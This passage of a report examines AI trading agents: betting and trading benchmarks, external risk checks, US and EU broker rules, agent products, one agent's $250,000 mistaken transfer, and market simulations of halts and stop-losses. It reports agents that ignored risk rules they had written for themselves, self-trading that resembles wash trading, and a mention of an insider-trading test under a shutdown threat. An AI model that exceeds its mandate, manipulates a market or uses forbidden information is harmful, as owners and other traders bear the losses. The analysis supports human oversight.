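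Models also differ in how much they bet before they have lost anything. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a standard psychological test in which players know the odds before they bet. Two models bet around 90% of what they had whatever the odds, while another usually bet under 30%. People adjusted their bets to the odds more than the models did. Switching to another model may therefore change an agent's risk-taking more than a loss would.

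### Losing for months

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models over a longer period. Five leading models of early 2026 bet on matches in a simulation of the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, the top division of English football. Each model made five attempts, with a starting balance that the paper scales to £100,000, and had to bet at least a penny on every match day. Every model lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 attempts ended with a balance of zero.

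Losses made some agents more cautious. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it had no advantage over the bookmakers and placed penny bets for the rest of the season. Claude Opus 4.6 cut its bets by 40% after a series of losses in one attempt, and in another it changed its forecasting method to rely more on the bookmakers' odds. The argument for financial limits depends on responses like these, which came from the two models that lost least.

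Such changes were rare. The agents chose their bets with forecasting programs they wrote themselves, and a loss didn't change a program unless the agent edited it. In at least seven attempts, the agent never updated its program, although new results arrived after every match day. Agents lost 11% on average in attempts where they kept adapting, compared with 70% where they never adapted. The strongest models were also the most likely to adapt, so adapting may not explain the smaller losses.

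*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in a simulated stock market, agents with a strong aversion to losses were more likely than agents with a weak one to keep their trading style after losing. The effect appeared in all four models tested, though it was weaker in DeepSeek. An owner who prompts an agent to be cautious about losses may therefore also make it more likely to keep a failing strategy.

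Poor forecasts and badly sized bets are a more likely explanation for the six bankruptcies than risk shifting. Grady and colleagues asked the agents for long-term growth and scored each attempt by the change in the logarithm of its balance, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. One Kimi K2.5 attempt ended when the agent accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match. The agent had written a correct function for sizing its bets, but its betting program never called it.

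Trading with real money adds fees and live counterparties. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid without human intervention. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) treats the contest as a test of how models behave without the discipline that a wider trading system can impose. The contest is limited evidence of how models respond to losing, because each model traded one account through a single run of prices, which makes it hard to separate a reaction to losses from luck.

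Prediction Arena has the same weakness, but its accounts ran for eight weeks, from January to March 2026. The six models, which also started with $10,000 each, lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi. On Polymarket, where they traded for about half as long, they lost only 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences in performance mainly to the accuracy of the models' first predictions and how well they used the correct ones. All six Kalshi accounts would have triggered a loss limit set at 15% of the starting balance, even though their losses were not a sign of misconduct.

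The models lost this money even though they regularly received a summary of their losses. All of them received it, so we can't tell whether they would have lost more without it. The software also capped the amount in any single market at 15% of an account's value. A similar cap in the football simulation would have cut Kimi's accidental bet from £114,000 to about £17,000.

Newer models still struggle to make money from trading. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang et al., 2026) had nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, develop strategies for mainland Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023. In 2024, none of the strategies beat investing equally in every share. An owner should therefore expect an agent to have losing periods even if it does nothing wrong.

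### Does the agent keep to the rules it was given?

An owner can write a risk mandate, such as a maximum bet or loss, into the agent's prompt. Researchers have only recently begun to test directly whether agents follow such mandates, with benchmarks such as RISCTrade (2026). The football simulation gives indirect evidence, because most of its agents discussed the same rule for sizing bets and many failed to follow it.

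That rule is the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of one's money to bet for the fastest long-term growth:

share = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r,

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each pound bet. For the $900 bet near the shutdown limit, p is 0.4 and r is 1, so the formula gives −0.2. A negative share means not betting at all. In nine of the 25 football attempts, the agent used no systematic rule when it placed its bets. In seven, it wrote code for the Kelly criterion and never ran it. These agents had set the rule for themselves, so they had no obvious motive to evade it. A limit that depends on the agent remembering to apply it can fail by accident.

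The same models did follow another rule, which was to bet only by a systematic strategy. Grady and colleagues set this rule because they worried that the models might remember the season's results from their training. Agents that broke it would lose their whole balance and face a ban from betting. GPT-5.4 noted in its reasoning that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but still followed its forecasting program. Grady and colleagues found no sign that other agents used remembered results, though they can't rule out hidden reasoning.

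The football simulation resembled the insider-trading test but had the opposite outcome. In both, the agent had information it wasn't supposed to use and faced a threat of shutdown. The threat was for missing a profit target in the insider-trading test and for breaking the rule in the football simulation. The models and tasks also differed, so the threat may not explain the different outcomes. Still, an owner who mentions shutdown in the prompt would do better to tie it to misconduct than to poor returns.

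A one-sentence reminder about conduct can affect two models differently. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) had two Claude models post bids and asks in a simulated market and checked whether they traded with themselves, which can look like wash trading. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding the reminder to its prompt reduced this to 2 of 30, with no clear loss of legitimate trading. Haiku 5.5 traded with itself in 2 of 120 sessions without the reminder. Adding it brought no detectable improvement and reduced legitimate trading by about a fifth. A check outside the model, which rejected any order that would trade with the agent's own, eliminated self-trades for both models with or without the reminder.

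## What limits does the law require, and which do AI trading agents have?

A check outside the model can stop an order regardless of what the agent decides, but only if someone builds it and every order has to pass it. The check could be in the code around the agent, or at the broker, the exchange or the clearing house (which guarantees that both sides of a trade deliver).

### Following one order

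Suppose an account holds $6,000 in cash and 400 shares of one stock, worth $10 each, and the owner wants the agent to hold no more than $10,000 of any one stock. The agent already has a bid waiting for 300 more shares at $9.97, and it now tries to buy another 500 at $10.10.

| Layer | What it can check | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own rules | Anything the prompt mentions | The agent, by ignoring or forgetting the rule |
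| Code outside the model | Order size and value, position, worst-case loss, daily loss, orders per minute | The owner or developer, and the agent if it can edit the code |
| Broker | Cash or margin, order size and price, total exposure, permission to trade options | The broker's risk staff |
| Exchange | Price, order size, message rate | The exchange, under its own rules |
| Clearing house | The deposits of its member firms | The clearing house |

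If the owner's limit exists only in the prompt, the agent may add the new order to its holdings, get 900 shares or about $9,000, and place the order. That total omits the waiting bid, which would bring it to 1,200 shares and $12,000. Ordinary code between the agent and the broker would catch this error if the developer made it count waiting orders.

The broker doesn't know the owner's limit unless it offers a setting for one, but it does check whether the account can pay for an order. The waiting bid ties up $2,991 of the cash and leaves $3,009, so the broker rejects a $5,050 order if the account can't borrow. The order goes through in a margin account because US rules let customers borrow up to half the price of the shares they buy.

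An exchange rejects orders at prices far from the market, orders of extreme size and messages that arrive too fast. A purchase of 500 shares passes all these checks. The exchange deals with the broker and generally can't tell which customers use agents. The clearing house has even less detail. For US shares, it offsets each member firm's purchases against its sales and collects a deposit from the firm, so the agent's 500 shares are combined into a much larger total. US rules for futures are stricter and require clearing brokers to set risk limits for each customer and screen orders against them.

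A rejection is also stronger than a warning. In 2022 a Citigroup trader overrode warnings and sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

### The check as code

A short program outside the model could enforce the owner's limits like this:

```
when the agent submits an order:
    if halted: reject
    if order value > order cap: reject
    if orders in the last minute >= rate cap: reject

    include the new order among the open orders
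    most_long  = shares held + all open buy orders
    most_short = shares held - all open sell orders
    largest    = larger of |most_long| and |most_short|

    if largest × price > position cap: reject
    if worst loss from any mix of fills > loss cap: reject
    record the order as open, then send it

whenever the account value changes:
    if value at start of day - value now >= daily loss limit:
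        halted = true
        cancel all open orders
        alert the owner
```

In the example, most_long is 400 + 300 + 500 = 1,200 shares, which are worth more than the $10,000 cap, so the program rejects the order. The program has to record each order before sending it. Otherwise, two orders that arrive together could both pass the check based on the same remaining room under the cap.

A short seller's potential loss is unlimited, so any loss cap rejects a short sale that nothing else covers. The account value should come from the broker, because an attacker may be able to alter the figures the agent reads.

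This check counts open orders, so it would also reject the fake bid for 5,000 shares from the spoofing example, but not the one for 170.

### What the law requires

US law makes brokers responsible for enforcing limits. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that are likely errors, such as accidental duplicates and orders with extreme prices or sizes.

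The SEC said when it adopted the rule that the thresholds should count orders entered, not just completed trades. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on a limit a developer has built into an agent. Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million to faulty trading software in 2012, was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm and is more specific about the controls.

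| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Price and size limits, and a check for duplicates | Allowed price range, maximum value and maximum volume |
| Total exposure | A credit or capital threshold for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits that count every order as soon as the firm sends it |
| Message rate | No separate limit | A maximum number of messages, and an automatic stop after too many repeated executions |
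| Emergency stop | None named | The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once |
| Loss limit | None | None |

The EU regulation lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only as a temporary exception for a specific trade. Risk staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

Neither rule requires a loss limit as such, and a threshold on exposure is a poor substitute. An agent that starts with $1,700 could spend all its money on shares and sell them for 1% less, a hundred times in a day. No order would exceed $1,700, yet the account would lose about $1,078.

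Firms can do more than the rules require. A broker could lower a customer's threshold after losses, and an EU firm could define its market risk limit as a maximum loss. The EU regulation leaves the size of that limit to the firm, but it requires firms to keep monitoring their exposure after trades and lists shutting down the algorithm as a possible response when a control triggers.

The US thresholds are meant to limit the broker's own exposure, since a customer who can't pay leaves the broker with the debt. A manipulator who pays in cash doesn't create that risk, so a credit threshold may never affect the manipulation. Both rules deal with surveillance separately.

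These rules also don't cover every trading agent. Someone who connects an agent to a personal brokerage account is usually not an investment firm, so the EU regulation doesn't apply to them directly. The US rule covers only securities, so it excludes event contracts on Kalshi and most cryptocurrency trading.

US supervisors and politicians have started to address agents, mostly with warnings and questions. FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers, named autonomous agents as a top concern in its 2026 report. According to a comparison of broker terms by the consumer finance site Finder, carried by Boston 25 News, FINRA warned that badly designed rewards could lead an agent to harm the investor. FINRA expects brokers to build their own framework for supervising agents. Its rules apply to agents as to any other technology, although they were not written for outside trading agents.

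In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether the agents might all trade the same way at once. They also asked whether a broker's obligations still apply when someone else's AI places the trade. The SEC had not answered publicly when Finder made its comparison. Wang and Saxena also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure covers banks' AI in general, so it is weak evidence about trading desks.

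### Published designs without limits

No rule requires a developer to build a loss limit into an agent, so the published code shows what developers do by choice. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, 7 of which came with code. None of the 7 enforced a stop-loss, a position cap or a drawdown limit outside the model.

The only stop-loss values found were in two releases. In one, the model writes the value into its report, and in the other, the value belongs to a strategy that the main program never runs. A third release lacks both the risk-monitoring agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

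Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much of this audit. It reviewed each release three times and had to cite the file and line behind every judgment. The three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a separate reading of the code settled the other seven. The main finding seems reliable, because an enforced limit would be easy to identify in the code.

None of the seven releases can place an order, however, so this is less alarming than it sounds. They are research prototypes that produce trading decisions or run backtests, and they can't lose money on their own. The risk begins when somebody connects one to a brokerage account without adding limits. One of the seven, TradingAgents, had over 100,000 stars by October 2026 on GitHub, a code-sharing site where stars roughly measure interest.

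Whoever adds the limits can't rely on the model's reasoning to enforce them. Even in its fastest configuration, TradingAgents took over four minutes to reach a decision, and a share price can fall a long way in that time. The limits should also run where the agent can't change them. Two of the seven releases run model-written code directly on the operator's computer, and that code might be able to change a limit stored there.

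### Why a cap on order size doesn't cap the loss

The size of an options order can differ greatly from its possible loss. A put option gives its holder the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until the option expires. The seller of the put receives a payment, the premium, and must buy the shares at the strike if the holder wants to sell. A call option gives its holder the right to buy.

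Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, describe an agent that sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys a put with a strike of $95. It receives $1 a share from the two trades together. If the share price falls below $95, the agent has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so the most it can lose is

($5 − $1) × 100 = $400.

If the agent leaves out the $95 put, it may have to pay $100 for shares that are worth nothing. The most it can lose is then

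($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900.

| Share price at expiry | Result with both puts | Result without the $95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The two positions have identical results unless the price falls below $95, which may rarely happen, so a summary of past results could make the $95 put look like a waste of money. If the agent never buys that put, it saves the cost, and its worst loss is slightly less than $9,900. If the put costs 60 cents a share, the worst loss would be $9,840.

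A cap on order size doesn't reflect the difference in risk between these positions. If the cap is set in contracts, the dangerous position even counts as smaller, because it consists of one option instead of two.

The broker's deposit requirement doesn't cap the loss either. With the share at $100, the usual US minimum deposit for selling a put without other protection is the premium plus 20% of the shares' value. That is about $2,100 here, roughly a fifth of the possible loss. After a crash, the owner could owe the broker thousands of dollars more than the account held. The broker can prevent this debt by making the owner set aside the full $10,000 for the shares, but the owner can still lose nearly all of that money.

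Selling calls without owning the shares is worse because, as with a short sale, there is no maximum loss. An agent that sells a call on 100 shares with a strike of $100, for $1 a share, loses $19,900 if the price reaches $300.

To cap the loss, a program has to calculate the worst result of the whole position before it sends the order, including what happens if only part of the order trades. An agent that has sold the $100 put and is still waiting to buy the $95 put is unprotected, and so is one that later closes the position by selling the $95 put before buying back the $100 put. The loss check in the pseudocode therefore covers any mix of fills.

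### What options agents enforce

Wang and Saxena then checked which of these limits exist in available software. They searched GitHub for agents that trade options and found 215, of which 129 had appeared in the two weeks around one programming contest. They scored 26 systems in detail, including every broker interface they found that lets agents trade options. The table shows how many had a limit outside the model that applies to every order before it is sent.

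| Type of system | Scored | Can place orders | Have such a limit | Can reach unlimited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Open-source projects with at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Open-source projects with fewer stars | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The total of 10 out of 22 makes the limits look more common than they are. Wang and Saxena picked the nine less popular projects to show a range of designs, and six of the ten systems with limits are in that group. Among the other systems that can place orders, 4 of 15 have a limit. The ten also include systems where a person must approve every order, so up to three of them may have no automatic limit.

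Only 4 of the 22 systems calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before an order goes out. Two of these are the interfaces of Robinhood and Alpaca, brokers that don't let agents sell options without protection. Of the 13 systems that can reach unlimited loss, 4 cap the size of orders.

Some controls exist but don't limit what the agent does. Seven systems have an approval step that is off by default, that a setting can remove, or that the agent can complete by itself. One broker's software has caps on order value and quantity but doesn't apply them to options orders. The football agents that wrote a rule for sizing bets but never ran it had the same problem.

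Two brokers require the customer to approve every order, but approved trades at both can still lead to unlimited losses. A customer may miss the risk in an order to sell an unprotected put, because the order looks routine and brings in money. A better approval screen would show the maximum loss, as calculated by the broker, and the customer would approve the order through a channel that the agent doesn't control.

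One of the best-protected systems was a contest entry with no stars that traded only simulated money. Fixed rules select its possible trades, and the model can only reject them. It sends both halves of a protected position as a single order, so neither half can trade alone. But like the other 25 systems, it doesn't verify where its news comes from or compare its market data with a second source. False news could still lead to a bad trade within every limit.

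The counts of systems that allow unlimited loss are based on the most permissive documented settings, including the highest options approval a customer can get, so many customers' agents would have less freedom. One person scored the first 13 systems, and a language model helped score the rest, so some borderline scores could be wrong. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent.

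FINRA already requires brokers to approve each customer for specific kinds of options trading, based on the customer's experience and finances. At most of these brokers, an agent inherits its owner's approval, although the owner's experience is a poor guide to how the software will trade. If brokers approved agents separately and didn't let them make unprotected sales, six of the eight interfaces would no longer allow unlimited loss. This would block a few legitimate strategies, but that seems a small drawback, since brokers wouldn't have to detect bad reasoning or false news.

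### What the brokers offer

The brokers' products differ mainly in how much of the customer's money the agent can reach.

| Service | Money the agent can use | Limits and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account that the customer funds | Customer can review trades first and can pause the agent |
| Coinbase for Agents | A separate sub-account | Customer sets the capital limit, the permitted assets and the maximum trade size |
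| Public | The customer's account, including borrowed money if margin is on | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| Webull | The customer's main account | Finder lists none |

The entries for Coinbase and Webull rely on Finder's reading of the companies' disclosures. Finder does not list a daily loss limit among the safeguards for any service.

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says that an agent can read all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in its own account. The page warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask, and the page doesn't mention a loss limit. Customers receive an alert for every trade, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Finder reports that trade approvals are on by default for agents inside Robinhood's own app.

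An outside agent connects to Robinhood through software commands. In the summer of 2026, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed one command that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Wang and Saxena classify the simulation as a step that the agent or the customer can skip. They also found that one Robinhood document describes agents as only buying options, while another describes them as also selling options protected by shares, cash or a second option.

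Public says that its agents check the available buying power before each order. If there isn't enough, the agent skips the trade, notifies the customer and tries again the next time its conditions are met. This check prevents trades that the customer can't pay for, but it doesn't stop an agent that has lost half the account from trading with the other half. If the customer's account allows borrowing, the agent borrows unless the customer turns this off. The account balance can serve as the loss limit only when borrowing is off.

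SoFi, another US financial company, offers a service called Composer that works more like a rule-based algorithm. The customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices before turning them on.

All of these companies place the risk of bad trades on the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets are missing, but not losses from falling prices or bad decisions.

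Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* makes the user responsible for spoofing, wash trading and other manipulation by the agent, whether or not the user intended it. The contract covers employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so customers may have different terms. It gives users a reason to watch for manipulation but doesn't describe a tool for recognising it.

Under the same agreement, pausing the agent stops new instructions but doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. A pause could therefore leave a fake bid in the order book, where it would keep misleading other traders and might still trade. The EU's emergency stop instead cancels waiting orders, and an owner needs both functions to stop an agent completely.

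### The Lobstar Wilde loss

On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip in cryptocurrency to a stranger on the social network X. It instead sent everything it had, worth about $250,000 by its own account. An OpenAI employee had built the bot a few days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Boston 25 News.

The instruction was the weakest kind of limit because it relied entirely on the agent to carry it out. The initial capital of $50,000 didn't cap the loss either, because the bot's holdings had apparently grown about fivefold and it could send all of them.

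The bot lost the money through a payment, so a check that covers only trading orders would have missed it. A daily loss limit would have triggered only after the money was gone. Finder writes that its advice to investors, which includes spending limits and manual approval, would not have stopped the loss, because the bot wasn't a customer of any of the platforms it compared. The same controls could have worked if the developer had built them in. A $500 cap on each payment, enforced outside the model, would have allowed a small tip and rejected the transfer of everything else.

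## What happens in the market when a loss limit triggers?

When an agent reaches its loss limit, a control can either halt the agent, which leaves it holding its shares, or sell the shares through a stop-loss order. Suppose an agent buys 300 shares at $100 with a loss limit of 3%, or $900, which triggers when the price falls to $97. The owner's result then depends on where the price goes next if the agent is halted, or on the price at which the stop-loss order fills if the shares are sold.

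| Later share price | Halt | Stop-loss that sells at $97 | Stop-loss that sells at $92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | −$900 | −$2,400 |
| $97 | −$900 | −$900 | −$2,400 |
| $80 | −$6,000 | −$900 | −$2,400 |

After a halt, the owner still holds the shares and loses more if the price keeps falling, whereas a stop-loss sells them and misses any recovery. A stop-loss set at $97 can also sell for less, because $97 is only the price that triggers the sale. If bad news arrives overnight and the share opens at $92, the order sells at $92. The owner could set a minimum price for the sale, but then the order might not trade at all.

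Such gaps are most dangerous for positions that can lose more than the account holds. Wang and Saxena describe a fund that had sold unprotected options on natural gas before the price jumped 18% in 2018. The fund lost everything that about 290 clients had invested, and warned them that they could also owe money to their clearing broker.

An agent that has borrowed money may not have a choice between the two controls. Its broker can sell the shares even after a halt, so the halt may only delay the sale until the price is lower.

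Halting an agent doesn't move the price for other traders, but a stop-loss adds a sale to a market that is already falling. Sales by several hundred agents can matter even in a busy market, where one agent's sale hardly would.

### How three models treat a losing position

To compare the controls, Wang and Saxena first measured how often three language models buy, sell or hold, then simulated agents that trade with the same probabilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times per snapshot, and returned an order to buy, sell or hold.

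Each snapshot showed recent prices and a position of 300 shares. The agent had either just bought the shares or was down 3% on them. Across snapshots, the price change over the last five minutes ranged from −6% to +6%. Half the snapshots also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

| | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells after the headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
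| Sells a losing position on falling prices alone | 0% | 89% after a 6% fall | Up to 33% |

When the models sold on the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without a headline, DeepSeek sold into a large fall because its position was losing, much as a stop-loss would. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing. These rates are rough, because each combination of price change, headline and position had only nine answers.

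The models responded more consistently to headlines. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases after a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation, even when a risk manager in the prompt urged them to protect capital. All three models sold everything after the fake Emulex press release from 2000. Luna nearly always held its shares after two other old hoaxes, usually to wait for confirmation.

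Gemini may have recognised a 2013 hoax tweet from its training data. It sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the tweet said "the President". A model's caution about famous hoaxes is therefore weak evidence that it would be cautious about a new one.

### The simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a share that is always worth $100. Every second, the price changes by

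λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount.

The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 a share and can rise fivefold when prices have been volatile, because buyers and sellers tend to withdraw then. Value traders, who know what the share is worth, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If somebody sells 200 shares a second, the price stops falling at about $97.50, where the value traders buy shares as fast as they are sold.

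Up to 800 agents trade in this market. Each starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, which is about how long TradingAgents takes. After ten minutes, one of three shocks occurs:

- A fake headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents. Without any agents, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.
- A large seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% without any agents.
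- A larger seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. This outside crash lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as the US "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices fell and recovered within an hour.

The table shows the average deepest fall over 50 runs with 400 agents that trade as DeepSeek did.

| Controls | Fake headline | Large seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
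| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt at a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The setting with the halt also caps each position at 300 shares. The agents already hold that many, so the cap only stops them from buying more. Doubling the cap changed the price falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the setting's effect on prices comes from the halt.

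### What the halt prevents

In the outside crash, DeepSeek agents sold as their positions lost money, and their sales nearly doubled the fall. The halt eliminated this effect because it stopped the agents once they had lost 3%, before they could sell into the worst of the crash. The halt also helped the agents' owners. Without controls, the agents sold 66% of the shares at prices at least 5% below their value, and the owners ended up 6.9% worse off than if the agents had held the shares. Luna agents added nothing to the crash because they never sold on price alone.

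The halt works less well against the fake headline because the agents sell before they have lost anything. It takes effect only once the first sales have pushed the price down by about 3%, which brings the remaining agents to their limits. In 6% of runs, the price still fell by 5% or more. Someone who sold the share short before posting the headline would profit from the fall without reaching any loss limit.

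Wang and Saxena also tested true news that lowers the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners lost 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points more than if they had held the shares. With the halt and the order freeze, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Wang and Saxena's conclusion that a halt does not trap investors in a falling stock is too general, because the test covers only a fall of a fixed size. If a company's shares kept losing value for weeks, a halted agent's owner would keep losing money until somebody sold the shares.

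### Why a stop-loss made the crashes worse

When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each stop-loss sale lowers the price, which can trigger another agent's stop-loss.

Whether one stop-loss sale triggers another depends on how far apart the agents' stop-loss levels are compared with how much each sale lowers the price. In this market, selling 300 shares lowers a calm price by 12 cents. If the levels are 10 cents apart, each sale triggers the next, and the price keeps falling until the agents have sold everything or the value traders buy enough to stop it. If they are 20 cents apart, the selling stops after the first sale.

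The 400 agents together hold 120,000 shares. Selling them all within a few seconds would lower the price by $48 even at the lowest value of λ, because the value traders would have almost no time to buy. The 50 runs without a collapse were probably those with Luna agents and the ten-minute seller, in which the price fell by only 2.6%, which shouldn't have triggered any stop-loss.

Real stop-losses would probably be less destructive than this. Investors buy at different prices and choose different limits, so their sales would trigger at more widely spread prices, and a share at half price would attract buyers who don't normally trade it. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. If many agents hold the same share, selling to limit each owner's loss can increase the losses of all of them.

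### Freezing orders and pausing the exchange

An order freeze is triggered by a fall in price, so it can start before an agent loses money. In the simulation, ordinary code blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls more than about 20 cents within one minute, which is three standard deviations of the price's movement in a calm minute. The code doesn't call a language model, so it can act while an agent is still deciding.

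Two agents that sell 300 shares each at about the same time can move the price by 24 cents, so false alarms are likely. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered 0.6 freezes on average and 400 Gemini agents triggered 2.4. A threshold of five standard deviations reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. At that threshold, the freeze and halt together still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

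The freeze could not prevent the stop-loss collapses, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. The price collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside crash. A developer who combines the two controls has to decide which one takes priority.

US exchanges have their own trading pause for large stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that boundary for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

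This pause never started in 300 runs of the fake headline with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' sales arrived over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 8.2% without triggering it. The pause was more useful in the outside crash, where it started about twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

Regulators are also considering market-wide controls. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which agent designs lead to herding.

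### How far the simulation applies to real markets

Wang and Saxena changed the model's assumptions one at a time. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek agents. A headline crash here means a fall of at least 5%.

| Change | Runs with a headline crash, 400 agents | Outside crash, no agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 100% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
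| Half as many value traders | 100% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Agents use a mix of the three models | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

In all 15 settings tested, the halt and freeze together kept price falls within 1.1 percentage points of those in runs without agents. Faster agents deepened the outside crash because they sold more before the value traders could respond. Different intervals spread out the sales and made the headline crash much rarer, though 600 agents still caused that crash in 97% of runs.

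To check whether the measured probabilities were a fair substitute for live decisions, they also had Luna make every decision in the ten minutes after the headline. The 200 agents crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the probabilities.

The number of agents needed for a crash is less realistic. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one share, while Robinhood's agent accounts hold about $1,700 on average. In a market five times deeper, Wang and Saxena needed 1,500 agents, which together hold $45 million of the share. They describe this number as about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but it would take about 26,000 average accounts, or 18% of the total, to hold as much, all invested in the same company. Such a crash is much more plausible in a thinly traded share.

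The simulation also gives loss limits only to the agents. If every trader were halted at a 3% loss, value traders would be removed too, since they show a loss until the price recovers, like the arbitrageur in the settlement example. Halving the number of value traders doubled the outside crash even without agents, so the result supports halting agents that sell in a panic, but not halting every trader at the same loss.

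### How a limit can make the worst losses larger

The simulated agents trade the same way whether or not they have a limit, but a real trader may choose different positions because of the limit, long before it triggers.

Many firms use value-at-risk limits, which restrict the probability of a large loss. For example, a firm might require that an account with $100,000 have at most a 1% chance of losing more than $10,000 in a month. A strategy with a 5% chance of losing $12,000 breaks this rule, but one with a 0.9% chance of losing $60,000 satisfies it, because the rule doesn't limit how far a loss can exceed $10,000.

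Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), worked out how a rational investor would respond to such a limit. The investor wants to end the period with as much wealth as possible but dislikes risk. The limit requires

P(final wealth ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted chance of ending below the floor, or 1% in the example with a floor of $90,000.

Under this limit, the investor buys protection against moderately bad outcomes and ends up with exactly the floor when they occur. The investor leaves the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of α, unprotected. Protection against them costs the most, so this is the cheapest way to comply. In those outcomes, the investor ends up with less than an investor without a limit would. The investor plans for these losses from the start, whereas an agent close to shutdown may begin to gamble.

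Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. In their model, this makes losses smaller than they would be without a limit. They also found that value-at-risk limits make share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found in a related model that such limits tend to reduce volatility but in some cases make extreme losses more likely. The effect on ordinary volatility is therefore less certain than the danger of extreme losses.

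These models assume an investor who calculates perfectly, but many language-model agents don't. A learning algorithm trained to maximise profit under a value-at-risk limit fits that assumption better, and could learn the same strategy without anyone intending it.

Setting α to zero removes the unprotected outcomes by requiring that final wealth never fall below the floor. Investors call this portfolio insurance, and one way to provide it is to sell shares as their price falls, which creates forced sellers. A US government report on the 1987 stock market crash, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote, concluded that selling by portfolio insurers encouraged other institutions to sell in anticipation of further falls.

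### Traders who profit from forced sales

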